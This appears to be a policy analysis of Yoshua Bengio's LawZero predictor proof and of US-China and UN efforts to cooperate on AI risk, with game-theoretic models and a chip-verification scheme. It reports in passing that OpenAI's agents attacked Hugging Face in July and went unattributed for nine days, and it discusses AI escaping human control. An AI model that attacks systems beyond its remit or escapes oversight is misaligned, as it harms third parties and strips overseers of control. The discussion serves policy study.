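LawZero's formal argument appeared on 14 July, the day before GZERO released the interview, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous even with its guardrail in place. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 particular wrong answers, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. Real errors aren't independent, so the proof also requires that training never reward a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Any push towards the dangerous pattern would then be accidental.

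The proof depends on some demanding assumptions. The paper specifies what separating facts from communication acts must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. It argues that dangerous predictors are rare among possible ones, which is plausible, but no one has measured this in a large model. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a guardrail with no evidence of a new kind of attack could rate it as safe. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor.

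Scientist AI could therefore strengthen a safety case without replacing one. *AI Safety* (2026) treats it as a complement to independent verification and operational controls on the whole system. A regulator would still have to check that the predictor LawZero built matches the one described in the proof.

### Will it arrive in time?

When Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April, LawZero had raised about $35 million. The Canadian and German money that followed is also far less than the billions Bengio expects a frontier-scale version to cost. He argues that it can reuse much of the existing technology, including the networks and most of the data, because the main changes are to the training objective and the data format. He also thinks the result could be more capable than current models, since a model that captures cause and effect should perform better in unfamiliar situations.

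Wiblin doubted this, reasoning that companies would invest more in the approach if it worked better. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already have. The mathematics has been public since July, so the first reason will soon stop being a good explanation if no large developer takes up the idea.

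Customers also want agents, and the July proof covers only a predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that a similar proof could cover an agent that uses the predictor to find which actions would achieve a goal safely. He was less sure about timing, telling the World Economic Forum that "whether we have enough time to engineer it and deploy it" is another question. He told Wiblin that, with stakes this high, even an approach that may come too late deserves a try. That is a good argument for funding LawZero, but it gives governments no reason to plan on the technology being ready.

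LawZero is working on two versions. The first trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size. The second adapts existing open-weight models, which is faster and could soon show whether they become more honest without losing ability. But adapting a model gives up the mathematical guarantees, so the version most likely to be ready in time would give a regulator weaker proof.

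## Cooperation between the United States, China and other countries

A law requiring approval binds only the developers within a government's reach. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a Chinese company could still publish a model that helped criminals attack American hospitals. Bengio therefore wants governments, especially those of the United States and China, to agree on limits that apply across borders.

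### The third-party argument

Bengio argues that someone in one country can misuse a model built in another to attack people in a third. The United States and China therefore both have to worry about attacks that use each other's models, he told Bloomberg in a passage that CEOInterviews reproduces. This is the reasoning behind the nuclear comparison he made in Geneva.

The argument requires only that the two governments fear the same outsiders. They don't have to trust each other or believe that AI could escape human control. Their shared interest is weaker for cyberattacks, where Bengio wants cooperation to start, than for biological weapons. An engineered virus would spread to both countries, whoever released it, but hackers choose their targets, and a gang that robs only American companies does China little harm.

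### When restraint pays

A simple game shows when a shared interest is enough. Suppose each country either screens its models, holding back those that would allow serious attacks, or releases them freely. Free release earns a country b in sales and influence. It also causes expected damage h to each of the two countries, because attackers could strike either one. With b = 12 and h = 10, a country's own payoffs are:

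| | Rival screens | Rival releases freely |
|---|---|---|
| Country screens | 0 | −10 |
| Country releases freely | 2 | −8 |

A country gains b − h, or 2 points, by releasing its models freely, whatever its rival does. But if both release freely, each ends up with −8 points instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever b is between h and 2h. If b is smaller than h, each country will screen its models without a treaty. If b is larger than 2h, both prefer free release and have nothing to negotiate.

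Countries make this choice repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation can hold an agreement together. Suppose that each side stops screening for good once it catches the other cheating, that catching a cheat takes k months, and that leaders value each month's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous month's. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

δᵏ ≥ b/h − 1

If b is 15, h is 10 and δ is 0.9, the agreement survives if inspectors catch a cheat within six months. If δ is 0.7, they have only one month. Leaders who think someone is about to win the AI race will care little about later months, so δ is likely to fall as AI speeds up. Inspectors would then have less time to catch a cheat, and their job would also be getting harder.

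Slowing AI development is a harder problem than screening models, because a country that slows down alone also falls behind. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Suppose each country gets 4 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it slows down alone. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is better when

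4p > 3p + (1 − p)

which means that p must be above one half. Inspections could provide that much confidence. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better even when the rival is certain to slow down.

Trump appears to see the race in this second way. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Bengio thinks everyone loses the race, because the winner would own a system it couldn't control. Much of their disagreement is about whether racing is worthwhile, and better inspections would not settle that.

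### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The nuclear agreement closest to Bengio's idea is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it in the middle of an arms race because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and both kept building warheads afterwards. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. The treaty is only part of the reason, but it shows that rivals can cooperate against third parties while competing with each other.

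Nuclear weapons are much easier to count than AI models. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. A model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Unlike a stolen bomb design, which can't be turned into a weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it.

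Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, so inspectors can measure how close a country is to a weapon. AI has no comparable measure, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. A treaty could restrict access to such a model, but if it banned the model, the flaws would remain and someone else could find them.

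A government can declare its own warheads, but frontier AI models belong to companies, and it can't declare what those companies haven't noticed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took nine days to connect them to the break-in. Nuclear treaties could also last because warheads changed slowly. New START was in force for 15 years, but an AI treaty that described dangerous models in technical detail could be out of date within a year.

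Nuclear diplomacy is also a weaker example than it used to be. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and this year's NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work now that China is a third nuclear "peer". But it considers agreements about AI in nuclear forces more promising than most other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi already reached one in 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

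Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI risk to disease. The comparison fits accidents such as July's, in which something dangerous escaped from a laboratory. But the record of cooperation on pathogens is not encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons program after joining.

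### Counting chips

Computing hardware is the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because it is hard to make and hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill, would take about 29,000 chips 100 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A data center of that size uses as much electricity as a town, which makes it difficult to conceal. Of the 500 largest known computing clusters, 75% are in the United States and 15% are in China, according to the UN Panel's figures in IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

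Under a treaty, each country could declare its large data centers, and inspectors could compare the declarations with chip sales, power use and satellite images. They could then check what the chips were doing by repeating randomly chosen pieces of the work that the owner had logged. If 1% of the log were false, 300 such checks would expose at least one false entry with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

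or 95%. Nobody has tried this on a frontier developer, and it would not reveal work on chips that the owner never declared. Companies would also have to let foreigners near their most valuable secrets, unless engineers could build equipment that checked the work without exposing it.

Counting chips becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a run that took 29,000 chips would take about 3,200 two years later. An agreement based on hardware could therefore help for a few years but would not last as long as nuclear safeguards have. It would also do nothing about models whose weights are already public.

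American export controls limit China's computing power, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreigners can't count from sales records. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days earlier, the United States had tightened the controls again and extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

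### What the Global Dialogue produced

The broadest talks on AI take place at the UN, where July's Global Dialogue was the first international forum on AI governance open to all 193 member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

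The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It lists themes on which views were converging, such as protecting children and helping poorer countries obtain computing power and skills, but contains no commitments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that organizers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments at the meeting therefore had different priorities from Bengio's, and many worried more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

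The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Participants in a later discussion, which Tanner and colleagues summarized, were mildly positive about the Dialogue but found it abstract. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorized any after that.

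The separate series of AI summits has drifted away from safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain refused. This June, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had lunch with AI executives in Évian, and the leaders' main AI commitments were about children's safety.

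The United States and China have each been recruiting other countries to their own projects. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, probably in Shanghai. These projects give countries a reason to choose a side, and they are not mainly intended to prevent catastrophes.

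### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held no official AI dialogue in 2025. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first talks under Trump were planned for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. At a meeting in New York that month, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

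The Washington summit ended on 25 September with an agreement to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although the two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

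Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals easier to understand and reduced the risk of accidental war. Such steps can matter a great deal in a crisis. American and Chinese experts warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked.

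A phone line would help only if someone answered and knew what had happened. China declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, the US government would have been unable to explain the attack for more than a week, because OpenAI didn't yet know the agents were its own. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" because regular contact beforehand would make a denial easier to believe.

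Bessent promised more cooperation before the next summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This comes close to Bengio's proposal that companies in both countries check their models for the most pressing dangers. But sharing methods would not oblige anyone to hold back a model that failed. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

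After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Such an agreement would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government has explained what counts as "major", or whether an officer who approves a machine's targets in seconds counts as involved.

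On the same day, Trump told the region's leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States would not allow regulation to stifle it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu's Turkish-language *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist" regulation. If he said "globalist", he left room for American rules and perhaps for a deal with Xi. Either version rules out the kind of treaty Bengio wants while Trump is president, unless he changes his mind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

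### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons show how slow a UN process can be even when the subject is narrow. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

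If the experts finish on time, 15 years will have passed between the first discussions and a text. Both countries' armed forces want these weapons, which explains much of the delay. Rules against misuse by outsiders might be easier to agree on, since no government would have to give up its own weapons. In AI development, though, the companies and armies that would have to show restraint are the ones that expect to gain most from the technology.

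### The Security Council speech and calls for a slowdown

In mid-September, Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls and described AI as "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). This was much more than he had asked for in Geneva. The day before Bengio's call for guardrails, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

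*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control. The third-party argument deals only with misuse. Bengio wanted licenses for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy, so the rule would cover the unreleased models behind July's attack.

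He also said that no company or country should develop an AI system "that could cause large-scale harm". Taken literally, this might forbid existing models, including those that their developers consider too dangerous to release without limits. He did not explain how one country would check that another was complying. The speech reads more like a statement of goals than a draft treaty. Its audience included the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution.

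Bengio argued to the Council that the companies had chosen to race and could slow down. "The race is not a law of nature", he said. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown in advanced AI development, and OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk had supported him. Bengio responded that a slowdown would "cost them financially", The News International reported. He seems to have been rejecting the idea that companies can't slow down until everyone else does, and evidently did not oppose a slowdown itself.

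The game explains why the companies gave up little by supporting a slowdown. Each can sincerely prefer that all of them slow down and still keep racing until it sees the others stop. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies in one city find that hard, a verified slowdown between rival states will be much harder. The companies have at least begun work on a joint standards body, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to host talks on their efforts to "pace the frontier".

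China's official language has also changed. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay may be partly diplomacy, since China gains by looking more responsible than Trump. But Qiushi's main readers are party officials, which suggests the essay was not written mainly to impress foreigners. If Chinese leaders believe its warning, they see less value in racing alone than Trump does.

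### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

American opponents of restraint mostly fear losing the US lead. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that US companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The worry is serious because the lead is short. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched a standard OpenAI model released about four months earlier, so American companies that paused alone for six months could fall behind.

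That is a good argument against a long pause by one side, but Bengio is asking for an agreement. His smallest proposal, screening models for misuse, would delay only the dangerous ones. Staying ahead does little to stop a criminal who downloads a Chinese model, and Bessent's complaint about cyberattacks is a reason to want Chinese companies to screen theirs. China would have to give up more than the United States in a deal, because its companies win users abroad by publishing their models' weights. The United States might have to offer something in return, perhaps access to chips, which it has just reduced.

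Critics also say that nobody could verify an agreement. This is largely true for software today, and a promise not to improve a model's training methods would be almost impossible to verify. Very large training runs are easier to detect. Wagman argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two sides would still have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, and in July even OpenAI's staff missed several. Some measures need little verification, though, because a country has its own reason to stop a dangerous release that would hurt it more than help it.

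The objection that the UN is too slow is harder to answer, because agents' time horizon could grow more than fourfold between the first Global Dialogue and the second. But the UN doesn't have to host every negotiation. Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May and agreed on an incident channel in September, although they promised much less than a treaty would require. The UN is better suited to giving every country the same facts. Its Panel wrote a report in about six weeks, and an international definition of an AI incident would be useful even if the great powers negotiated everything else among themselves.

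### The two-power problem and the middle powers

A deal between the United States and China could make other countries worse off. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament, and other members still complain that the five have not kept it. An AI agreement might similarly reserve the strongest models for American and Chinese companies in the name of safety. Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, told Kawamori that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries "leaves other countries with a lot of questions".

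Bengio shares this worry in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI power*, where he compares future dependence on AI to today's dependence on oil and says that two countries in control of AI "will basically call the shots". His remedy, a cooperative race between two governments, could make that more likely because it would still leave the rest of the world dependent on them.

Middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea could try to prevent this by acting together. By the Panel's count, all countries other than the United States and China have only about 10% of the largest computing clusters, so even a united coalition would have two thirds of China's share. It could not win a race, but it would have other leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory those chips need. The EU can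 keep unsafe models out of a market that American companies want.

A coalition could also do things that the United States and China can't easily do themselves. Neither country would accept the other's inspectors, so the coalition's experts could inspect data centers in both, as officials from neutral states have often monitored ceasefires. Its members could agree on common safety requirements, so that a developer refused approval in one member country couldn't get around them by moving to another. And it could pay for research that companies neglect, as Canada and Germany have begun to do with LawZero.

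Such a coalition would be hard to keep together. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, and many of these countries depend on the United States for defense as well as for AI. Trump has already threatened tariffs over Europe's technology rules. A country that on its own blocked an American model would be easy to punish, so the members would have to promise in advance to act together and share the cost.
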